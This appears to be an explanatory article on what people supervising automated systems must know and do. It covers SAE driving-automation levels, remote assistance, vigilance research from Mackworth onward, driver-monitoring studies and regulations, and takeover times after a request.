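# Competence requirements for people who supervise automated systems

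## Who supervises automated systems, and what is asked of them

Human supervision of automation means having a person watch a machine that does a task by itself, or take the task back when the machine cannot continue. Pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff supervise power grids and chemical plants, and officials supervise software that ranks applicants or flags payments. Competence requirements are rules about what these supervisors must know and be able to do. They range from an ordinary driving licence to an employer's training course or a duty in a statute. Engineers and lawyers have worked out the supervising roles in most detail for road vehicles, where the person at the wheel can have quite different duties in two cars from the same maker.

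### One motorway drive in two cars

Suppose a woman is driving a BMW iX3 on a German motorway with the Motorway Assistant switched on. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, and BMW lets her take her hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as she keeps watching the road. Roadworks shift the lanes to the left, but the old markings are still visible, and the car begins to follow them towards a row of barriers. The system has not detected a problem, so no alarm sounds and she has to notice the danger herself. She sees the barriers, takes the wheel and steers into the new lane.

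A driver in a traffic queue can use Personal Pilot L3, an option that BMW introduced for the 7 Series in 2024. The system does all of the driving at up to 60 km/h, and she may read her emails. It does not work in construction zones, according to BMWBLOG, so the car signals her to take over before it reaches the barriers. She has no duty to look for barriers until that signal. She must then work out where she is, put her hands on the wheel and drive through the roadworks herself.

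The iX3 has partial automation and the 7 Series has conditional automation. The terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must still notice and respond to other vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. SAE's public chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), reads "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does the whole driving task within set conditions of road, speed and weather, and a person takes over on request. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary, so anyone on board is a passenger.

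In the iX3, the woman monitors, which means she looks for trouble without waiting for an alert. In the 7 Series she needs only receptivity, the ability to notice an alert and turn her attention to it. SAE International explains the difference by pointing out that a person can hear a telephone ring without having been listening for it.

SAE and the British law reform bodies disagree about how much receptivity can cover. Under SAE's definition, the person in a Level 3 car must also react to evident failures that trigger no takeover request, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but not a mirror glass that drops out of its housing. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission rejected this requirement even for a burst tyre. They pointed out that fully engaged drivers often fail to cope with a blowout, and that a person playing loud music may not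 hear a siren. They concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the person responds to nothing except a clear and timely request. Their position seems more consistent, because a person who is allowed to read emails is no longer expected to collect the information needed to respond to an unannounced emergency.

### Five supervising roles

SAE reserves the verb "supervise" for drivers using Level 1 and Level 2 systems. At least five roles around automated vehicles involve supervision in the ordinary sense.

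| Role | What the person must notice | How fast they must act | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 2 car | Hazards on the road and errors by the system, with or without a warning | At once | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car | A takeover request and, for SAE, an evident vehicle failure | Within the time budget, at least several seconds | Steering wheel and pedals, after a spell of not driving |
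| Safety driver in a test vehicle | Errors by a prototype whose weaknesses are still partly unknown | At once | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Remote assistant | A vehicle's call for help and the obstacle its cameras show | No fixed limit, since the vehicle ideally waits at a standstill | A screen, from which to send advice, a new path or permission to proceed |
| Remote driver | Everything a driver must notice, through a video link | At once, with the network's delay on top | Steering wheel, pedals and monitors in an office |

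The time budget in the second row runs from the takeover request to the moment the person must be in control. SAE sets no upper limit on it. The Law Commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need, though reviews suggested that 10 seconds may be adequate. A car at 60 km/h covers about 170 metres in that time. The driver of a Level 2 car has no such time budget, and at 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres for every second the driver looks away.

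A safety driver sits in the driver's seat and does much the same job as a Level 2 driver, but in a vehicle that its developer may intend to operate without any human help. SAE International therefore classes a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even while an employee, whom it calls the in-vehicle fallback test driver, watches it and stands ready to brake. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers only people seated in the test vehicle. It excludes people who do the same job remotely, on the ground that too little was known about such testing to offer even preliminary guidance.

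Remote assistance is easily confused with remote driving because both happen at a desk, but a remote assistant never steers. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees on camera that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks and the vehicle drives it. The vehicle remains responsible for safe driving throughout. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* reports a consequence of this described by Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles. Frequent calls for help cost money but are not a safety problem, while a vehicle that fails to detect that it needs help, and so never calls, is dangerous. The assistant's skill makes no difference in that case, because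 the assistant does not know that there is anything to look at.

A remote driver steers and brakes over a network, so network delay affects their control of the vehicle. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, collected the measurements available at the time. Field tests on 4G networks found delays of roughly 75 to 185 milliseconds. Some studies found little effect on driving when a constant delay stayed below 170 or 300 milliseconds, and others found worse driving above 300 or 700. On a closed track, a remote driver could still hold a lane at 30 km/h with a constant delay of half a second. Varying delay is harder to handle than constant delay. One team halved driving errors by lengthening a varying delay that averaged 97 milliseconds to a constant 358. Goodall warned that this added delay could be disastrous in a sudden emergency.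 Most of these tests took place in simulators or other low-risk settings. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 100 km/h travels more than eight metres before the driver's braking command reaches it.

### Competence, fitness and performance

SAE defines the fallback-ready user as somebody "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" who is also receptive to requests. This definition combines competence, fitness and performance, which competence rules have to treat separately. Competence is lasting knowledge and skill, which here means being able to drive and knowing what the system can and cannot do and what its signals mean. Fitness is the person's condition at the time, such as being awake, sober and well. Performance is what the person does when they need to act, and neither competence nor fitness guarantees it. An experienced, well-rested driver can still be watching a lorry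 when the car drifts towards a barrier.

Competence, fitness and performance need different checks. An examiner can establish competence months in advance, and a licence or certificate would do this for remote staff. Fitness needs checking on the day, and it changes during the day. The closest thing to a check on performance is continuous observation. BMW's iX3, for example, will not set off at a green light if the cabin camera indicates that the driver is not paying attention to the road. However, a camera records only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a hazard while thinking about something else.

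SAE assigns the role according to the system's design and instructions, regardless of whether the person can perform it. Someone who has improperly fallen asleep in the driving seat of a Level 3 car is therefore still its fallback-ready user. This makes sense for classifying systems, because otherwise a car's level would change whenever its user fell asleep, but it is a poor guide to how safe the car is at that moment. A nominal supervisor is a person whom a maker, an employer or a law has formally assigned to watch or take over, whether or not that person can do so effectively. A sleeping user is an obvious example. A less obvious one, and a harder problem for anyone who writes competence rules, is an alert and well-trained person who has too little time, too poor a view or the wrong controls to change the outcome.

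### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this happens is "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing about industrial plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control of chemical and other processes. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody would have designed as a job.

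The operator's main remaining duties are to check that the automatic system works properly and to take over when it does not. Bainbridge explained that taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and a current picture of its state. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who was once expert may be clumsy after a long period of watching. Operators learn how the process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often. A current picture takes time to build up, and someone who has not been controlling the process does not have one. Because operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, they need more skill than before but have had less practice.

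People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge pointed out a further, logical problem with monitoring. Designers often use a computer because it can weigh more variables or decide faster than a person can. In that case, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

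Bainbridge also noticed that the early automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She did not argue against automation. Her remedies included a period of manual control in each shift, simulator practice where that was impossible, and better alarms and displays. She also pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

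Bainbridge argued from experience of process control, with little experimental data, and her argument applies unevenly to cars. Most people who use a Level 2 system still drive by hand every day, so their steering and braking skills should fade far more slowly than a plant operator's skills. Their main difficulty is staying attentive, which the Law Commissions called the "problem of passivity" because people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take an active part in it. The user of a Level 3 car does not have to monitor the driving, but starts each takeover with an out-of-date picture of the traffic. At Level 4 the vehicle performs the emergency stop itself, which removes the most urgent duty, but the remote assistant is still left with the situations that the vehicle could not resolve, as Bainbridge described. Her argument counts against the assumption that a supervisor's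 presence will make up for whatever the machine lacks. It does not show that an automated system is more dangerous overall than a manual one, because a machine that prevents a hundred ordinary errors can be worth having even if its supervisor handles the next problem badly.

### The roles on the road in late 2026

Companies introduced remote assistance with driverless taxis, and Goodall listed Waymo, General Motors' Cruise and Nissan among those that had used it by 2020. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported in December that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents. When an operator moves a vehicle from supervised testing into driverless service, the safety driver leaves the car and the remaining human help is remote.

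Fallback-ready users have become rare. Until early 2026 BMW and Mercedes were the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, and both have since withdrawn it from their new models. Mercedes's system, Drive Pilot, worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways. WardsAuto reported that in the United States, where the system appeared in late 2023, Mercedes restricted it to 40 mph (64 km/h) and to California and Nevada. In January 2026 Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company had dropped it for the time being. Few Americans can have used it, because Mercedes-Benz USA's *Service Campaign Notification* (2025) for a Drive Pilot software update covered 114 cars. BMW confirmed in March 2026 that the revised 7 Series would not have Personal Pilot L3. Its head of development, Joachim Post,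 said that demand had been too low to make the system profitable.

Neither company has given up on Level 3 for good. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and BMW says it will return when there is a business case. Walford reported in October that General Motors plans to start with a luxury electric car (*Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). China has gone furthest in the meantime. It approved two electric saloons, from Changan and Arcfox, for pilot operation in parts of Beijing and Chongqing (TechNode, *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving*, 2025). The Changan may drive itself only in congestion, in a single lane and at up to 50 km/h. TechInsights (2026) judged in April that these were policy trials, not commercial launches. Volkswagen obtained a permit in October to test Level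 3 on public roads in Hefei, but the permit does not allow it to sell such cars to customers (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026).

Most buyers can instead get Level 2 systems. Mercedes scheduled early access to its replacement system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, for December in selected Californian cities, and Ford plans a hands-free system for an electric pickup priced at $28,350. BMW's switch from Level 3 to Level 2 is the clearest example. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) puts the price of the old option at €6,000 and estimates that the new one will cost about €1,450, its price in the iX3. The new system can be used at more than twice the driving speed, but the driver has to watch the road again.

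## How long people can monitor a system that rarely fails

Systematic research on monitoring began with British airborne radar operators in the Second World War. On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, they watched their screens for the faint blips that marked German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, these operators were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known results in 1948.

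### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler task. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step each second. Participants had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

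People noticed fewer of the pointer's skips over time, even though the skips were easy to see. According to the National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Other laboratories found the same downward curve at different levels of accuracy. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces three early curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, they fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

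A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth told one group to expect a telephone message, and after an hour a caller encouraged them to try harder. Detections rose sharply after the call, although waiting for it had made performance worse overall. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that was supposedly entering a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, but this warning had no effect.

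The size and speed of the decline vary with the task. In *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found a small loss that was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving displays, including Mackworth's clock, partly to tired eyes. He also strongly criticized the data, because few experimenters had measured how many signals a fresh participant could detect, most gave hardly any practice, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

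### Missing a single failure

Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, but a good automated system may run for weeks without an error that its supervisor has to catch. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to this situation with a flight simulation in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. The simulation had three tasks: keeping the aircraft on track, managing fuel and watching the engine gauges. One group did all three at once, a second only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

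People doing all three tasks were worse at detecting the automation failure than people were at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them detected the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Detection declined in the same way on the simple vigilance task, but the group that only monitored the simulation detected the failure equally well early and late.

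This agrees with an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in which participants did other work while an automated system looked after the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at noticing failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. The researchers called the lapse "complacency", but it seems a reasonable response to experience, since people with other work to do gain little by checking something that has been steady for 20 minutes.

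A driver using partial automation is supposed to have only one task, watching the road, as did the people who did well in the experiment. But the experiment lasted only half an hour and gave those people nothing else to do. A driver with a telephone can take on a second task at any time, and then resembles the group that missed the failure.

### Lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold or not looking

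A person may report fewer signals for different reasons, and a supervisor's employer would want to know which one applies. Since the 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to distinguish these reasons. As Gawron (2019) explains in *The Watching*, every event, signal or not, produces some activity in the observer's nervous system. Signals produce more activity on average than other events, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer needs a threshold and reports a signal whenever the activity exceeds it. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection.

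Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average activity for signals and for non-signals, measured in standard deviations. If both follow a normal curve of the same width, it can be calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose an observer starts a watch with a d′ of 3 and a threshold two standard deviations above the non-signal average. The table shows three ways the observer's hit rate could fall from 84% to 69%.

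| Observer | Threshold | d′ | Hits per 100 signals | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 3.0 | 84 | 23 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 2.5 | 3.0 | 69 | 6 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 2.0 | 2.5 | 69 | 23 |
| Later, not looking 18% of the time | 2.0 | 3.0 while looking | 69 | 19 |

A researcher needs to count false alarms as well as hits to distinguish these cases. A stricter threshold cuts false alarms to about a quarter, while lower sensitivity with the same threshold leaves them unchanged. In the last row, the observer has only looked away, but calculating d′ from the hit and false-alarm rates would give about 2.6, which would look like a loss of sensitivity.

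A stricter threshold can even be sensible. Observers set it according to a ratio, β: how much likelier the activity at the threshold is to come from a signal than from a non-signal. Gawron gives the best value as

β = (P(N) ÷ P(S)) × (V(CR) + C(FA)) ÷ (V(H) + C(M))

where P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of a non-signal and a signal, V is the value of a correct rejection or a hit, and C is the cost of a false alarm or a miss. With Mackworth's clock, the first ratio is 99. If all the values and costs were equal, the best β would also be 99. The observer in the table starts with a β of about 4.5 and moves to about 20 with the stricter threshold, which is closer to the optimum. At the optimum itself, this observer would miss slightly more than half the signals. Rarity alone can therefore justify ignoring doubtful signs, unless a miss is far more costly than a false alarm. On a motorway it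 is, but a driver who has met no errors for months may still come to treat an odd movement of the wheel as nothing.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how much of the observed decline comes from lower sensitivity. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results, concluding that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority.

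David Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2016. Most modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When people adopt a stricter threshold for reporting a target, hits fall but false alarms are already too rare to fall much, so calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures and included names of other creatures as tempting wrong answers. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they analysed all the responses together. When they compared the targets with only the tempting wrong answers, the apparent decline disappeared, but the shift to a stricter threshold remained.

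Klein and Feltmate think it is unjustified to rule out sensitivity loss in every situation, and point out that Thomson's team ignored much of the older literature. A newer method measures how detection changes with the strength of the signal. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used it in 2021 and found that sensitivity fell, the threshold became stricter, and people more often had lapses in which they failed to respond at all. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), later studies with the same method found robust evidence only for the stricter threshold and the increase in lapses.

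This distinction matters for setting competence requirements because instruction, feedback and a realistic idea of the consequences can in principle shift a person's threshold, but they cannot help someone who is looking at a phone see a barrier.

### Why performance declines

Signal detection theory describes the decline but does not explain it. The oldest of the main current explanations is that attention draws on a limited mental resource, which continuous use depletes faster than the person can restore it. Its supporters point out that monitoring is hard work even though it looks dull. Grier et al. (2003) cite high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand and effort of a task. Harder tasks and lack of sleep also tend to produce steeper declines. But depletion does not easily explain why performance can fall within minutes, or why a short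 break or a change of task restores it so quickly.

Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation in 1997, that the task demands so little that responding becomes automatic and the mind drifts. People report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on, and in some experiments they perform better when researchers make the task more varied or engaging. The high workload ratings count against this account, because people who respond automatically should not find the task exhausting. The account also does not easily explain why performance declines in complex tasks that nobody could do automatically.

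Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two in 2015. They assume that the amount of mental resources stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping it on a task requires executive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts towards a goal. As this control weakens over time, resources shift from the task to the person's own concerns. This would explain why monitoring feels effortful even though people end up daydreaming. However, researchers have tested the theory little, and it doesn't clearly explain why control should weaken. Robert Kurzban and colleagues make a related proposal, that people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the other things they could be doing. On this account, watching a machine that hardly ever fails has very little benefit.

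Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will cover every case. The theories suggest rest if resources run out, a more interesting task if people are bored, and a reward or a reminder if control weakens. Some experiments support each remedy. Making the task more demanding has the least predictable effect. In a 1963 experiment, people who had to watch three displays instead of one began to miss signals almost immediately. In other experiments from the same period, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout.

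Practice can help if the signal is always the same. The National Academies describe an experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Supervisors of automated systems rarely have this advantage, since the failures that matter most may look unlike anything in their training. Trainers also have to choose how often to present failures. Gawron reports that people who see frequent signals in training come to expect them at work, so their detection declines more steeply when few appear. According to the National Academies, people who trained with frequent signals still did better in later tests than those who trained with rare ones. Both findings can be true if frequent signals raise the starting level of detection and also steepen its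 decline, but no rate is obviously best.

### The argument that perfect vigilance is impossible

In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further. They argue from this research that no person can achieve perfect vigilance, whatever their training or motivation. They define perfect vigilance as absolute, uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings.

Sharpe and Tyndall base their argument on how the brain works. Attention seems to work in pulses, so that perception improves and worsens slightly several times a second. Over longer periods, activity fluctuates in the networks that direct attention, and the chemical systems that support alertness cannot sustain the same output indefinitely. Another network, which is active when the mind wanders, helps to consolidate memories, so time away from the task also serves a purpose. Even people who are awake and rested have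 brief lapses and microsleeps, which become more frequent the longer they work. Sharpe and Tyndall add that people must refresh a goal from time to time to keep it in mind, which requires a brief shift of attention. Individuals differ in how fast and how far their attention declines, but even the best performers decline. They conclude that designers should stop relying on willpower and training, give continuous watching to machines, and keep people for tasks that need judgement.

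The evidence that people cannot stay perfectly vigilant is convincing, partly because a single lapse is enough to prove it. Some of this evidence is less relevant to supervision than it appears. A driver whose perception dips for a tenth of a second will still see roadworks that are in view for five seconds. To judge whether imperfect vigilance is good enough, one needs to know how long the lapses last, how long a hazard stays visible and what happens if the person misses it.

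Sharpe is more cautious in a later paper with Horne and Blacker, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (2026). They write that attention "may be" bounded by biology, call this an open empirical question, and suggest that the distinction between hard and soft limits may be too blunt. Their practical claim is narrower and easier to defend. They argue that people are badly suited to passive, prolonged tasks concerned with rare events, and that description fits supervising a reliable machine.

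### When imperfect monitoring is good enough

A 1977 experiment for the American aviation regulator shows how much monitoring performance depends on the time available (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*). Forty-eight students each monitored 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours on a simulated radar display, built for a future in which air traffic controllers would mostly watch computers. Ten times in each half-hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, which stood for a malfunction that the computer had not detected. The number stayed on the screen for up to a minute.

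The students missed only one of the 1,920 such malfunctions. They took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond with 4 aircraft and 3.7 seconds with 8, and did not slow down significantly over the two hours in either case. With 16 aircraft, the average was 7.6 seconds and rose during the session. Their slowest responses became slower while their quickest barely changed, as one would expect if their attention lapsed more often. Electrodes near the eyes showed that 12 of the 48 students closed their eyes, for 2.4 seconds on average, when they had yet to respond to a malfunction.

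This would be excellent performance in a control room where operators have a minute to respond to a fault. At 130 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in 2.5 seconds and about 275 metres in 7.6. The same attention could therefore be adequate for a remote assistant whose vehicle has already stopped but inadequate for the driver of a Level 2 car. The students also had a signal every three minutes on average, which may have helped keep them alert, but performance can decline even when signals are frequent. In a comparable study that Thackray and colleagues discuss, people watched a display of 32 symbols with a signal every 100 seconds on average, and their average response time still rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes.

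Sharpe and Tyndall discuss evidence that, after intensive training, US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than the usual limits. They reply that even elite performers fluctuate when researchers look closely, and that these people manage their attention well but still have limits. This defends the claim that nobody can be perfectly vigilant, but it allows that some people may be vigilant enough for a particular job. If selection and training let a soldier perform well for an extra hour, the soldier may be good enough for a one-hour watch. This would be difficult to extend to the public, because a car maker cannot select its customers for attention or put them through military training.

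The evidence from lifeguards points the other way, since somebody can drown quickly and the lifeguard has to notice without an alarm. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies, some of them by Sharpe, in which trained lifeguards became significantly worse at detecting drowning within 10 minutes. They say this happened regardless of experience. According to the 2026 paper, the earliest decline came at five minutes, and experience, working memory and the number of bathers all affected the decline but never eliminated it. Experience therefore seems to help somewhat, but not enough to make continuous watching safe.

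Sharpe, Horne and Blacker also cite a review of several occupations that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes, often with a partial eta squared above 0.70. They take this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out the variation due to other factors in the analysis, such as stable differences between people. A large value shows that the decline was consistent, but doesn't measure how many drowning swimmers the lifeguards missed.

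Breaks are the best evidence that an employer can reduce the problem. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An employer can rotate lifeguards, safety drivers or remote staff, but there is no agreed figure for how often. According to the 2026 paper, this is because no standard for the maximum length of continuous monitoring is based on this research. Published figures range from 5 minutes for lifeguards to 45 minutes for plant operators in direct control of a process. A private motorist driving alone has nobody to rotate with, and can take a break from monitoring only by stopping or by driving manually for a while.

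**Doubts about laboratory studies.** Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has argued that experimenters cause the decline by making people keep an artificial and meaningless watch. Some older evidence supports him. Thackray and colleagues mention a critic who never found the typical early drop in realistic simulations of radar and sonar searches. Researchers have also made their tasks less realistic to measure sensitivity, for example by choosing signals so faint that people make plenty of false alarms. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which detection also worsens over time. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by knowing their procedures and anticipating events. The laboratory results seem to show the direction of the change reliably, but an employer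 or a regulator cannot use them to predict how many failures a supervisor will miss in a particular job.

### What drivers do with partial automation

Studies on public roads, which avoid the artificial task, suggest that drivers choose to look away as well as drift into inattention. In 2021 Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 20 drivers who borrowed cars for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. At first they behaved much as they did when driving manually. After a month they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

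Ten people are a small sample, and a driver without hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. Alberto Morando and colleagues at the same university compared where Tesla owners looked before and after switching off Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, on 290 occasions. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and at things unrelated to driving more, and they did not make up for this with longer looks ahead.

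The change over the first month may continue with ownership. In 2019 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published a Virginia Tech study that compared owners of cars with partial automation to people who had only borrowed one. The owners were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as with it off, while the borrowers were less likely to be distracted with it on. The two groups were different people, so the comparison does not prove that familiarity caused the difference, but it fits the pattern in the Volvo study and the "complacency" that Parasuraman and colleagues found when the automation's reliability was constant.

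None of these studies measured crashes. Drivers may look away more when the road is empty, and the system may prevent some of the errors that looking away would otherwise cause. When the Institute and its sister organisation examined insurance and crash records for Nissan and BMW cars in 2024, they found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. This does not prove that partial automation is dangerous, but it makes it hard to argue that the benefits clearly outweigh the loss of attention.

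### Machines that watch the driver

Car makers try to keep drivers attentive by having the car monitor them. The simplest method is a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel. It works badly because an attentive driver who rests a hand lightly on the wheel may set off a warning, while one who tugs at it without looking up does not. Other wheels detect touch instead. A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing, which is a better indicator of attention but not a direct measure of it. If the driver does not respond to a warning, the warnings become louder or more numerous. Some cars eventually slow to a stop, and some lock the driver out of the automated system for the rest of the journey.

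Sharpe and Tyndall generally favour this approach. They suggest gradual warnings where the risk is moderate and automatic intervention where it is high. They also want designers to test whether such systems detect lapses reliably, and they worry that people will come to depend on them. Mackworth's telephone call gives some reason for optimism, because an outside interruption improved detection. But the call came once in two hours, and drivers may respond quite differently to a warning every few minutes.

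In a 2024 study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, fourteen people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on. The car checked their attention through the steering wheel. It gave 3,858 warnings, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers usually responded within three seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and the warning stopped. Between the first week and the last, initial warnings became about a quarter more frequent, while escalated warnings fell by nearly two-thirds. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and what to do when the warning came.

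The Institute's president, David Harkey, concluded optimistically that escalating warnings are very effective at changing behaviour. He was right, but the behaviour that changed was the one the sensor measured. With a camera, it would be harder to stop the warnings with a nudge, and a driver who has to look up will at least see the road. But a driver could still learn to glance up just before each warning and then return to a telephone, which would produce regular short looks instead of continuous attention.

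Drivers cannot avoid the penalty of a lockout by nudging the steering wheel, but many users of systems with lockouts still have an unrealistic view of the technology. In a 2022 survey by the Institute, about 40% of regular users of Autopilot and of General Motors' Super Cruise, which uses a camera, said that the system had at some point locked them out. Yet 42% of the Autopilot users and 53% of the Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These figures are self-reported and do not show what the same people would have done without lockouts. In March 2024, the Institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

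UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets international requirements for partial automation. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and prompt the driver to look at the road within five seconds of looking away. If the driver does not respond, the car must escalate its warnings and finally stop. If a driver stays disengaged for long periods, the car must also prevent the driver from switching the system back on until the car is restarted. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways, which makes the camera more important because the wheel no longer provides information about whether the driver is engaged.

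A separate European Union rule covers all driving, including manual driving. Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the Union has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone or the lower part of the dashboard. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The rule requires only a warning, so a driver who ignores the warning keeps control of a moving car.

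Both limits are generous by the standards of research on manual driving. A large American study in 2006 found that looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Regulators have a reason to allow longer glances, since drivers warned after every two-second glance would get annoyed and learn to ignore the warnings. But at 130 km/h a car travels 126 metres in 3.5 seconds and 180 metres in five. In the roadworks where the BMW iX3 follows the old lane markings, a driver who looked away could reach the barriers before the first warning was due.

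## What happens after a takeover request

A driver using conditional automation may stop watching the road, so her part in keeping the car safe begins with the takeover request. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how drivers respond, most of them since 2015 and nearly all in driving simulators. They report response times from under a second to about 25 seconds. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in what the researchers measured and how much time they gave drivers, and only part of it from differences in the drivers' ability.

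### From the alert to stable driving

Suppose the BMW 7 Series sounds a tone and shows a message as it approaches the roadworks. The woman reading her emails has to notice the alert and understand it. She then looks up, usually within a second, while putting down whatever she is holding and moving her hands and feet to the controls. *Safe performance of other activities in conditionally automated vehicles* (Kinnear, Stuttard and colleagues, 2020), a review by the British transport research company TRL, gives typical times of 1.5 to 1.8 seconds for the first touch of the steering wheel and about 1.5 seconds for a foot to reach the pedals. People move and think at the same time, so these times overlap and can't be added together to get a total.

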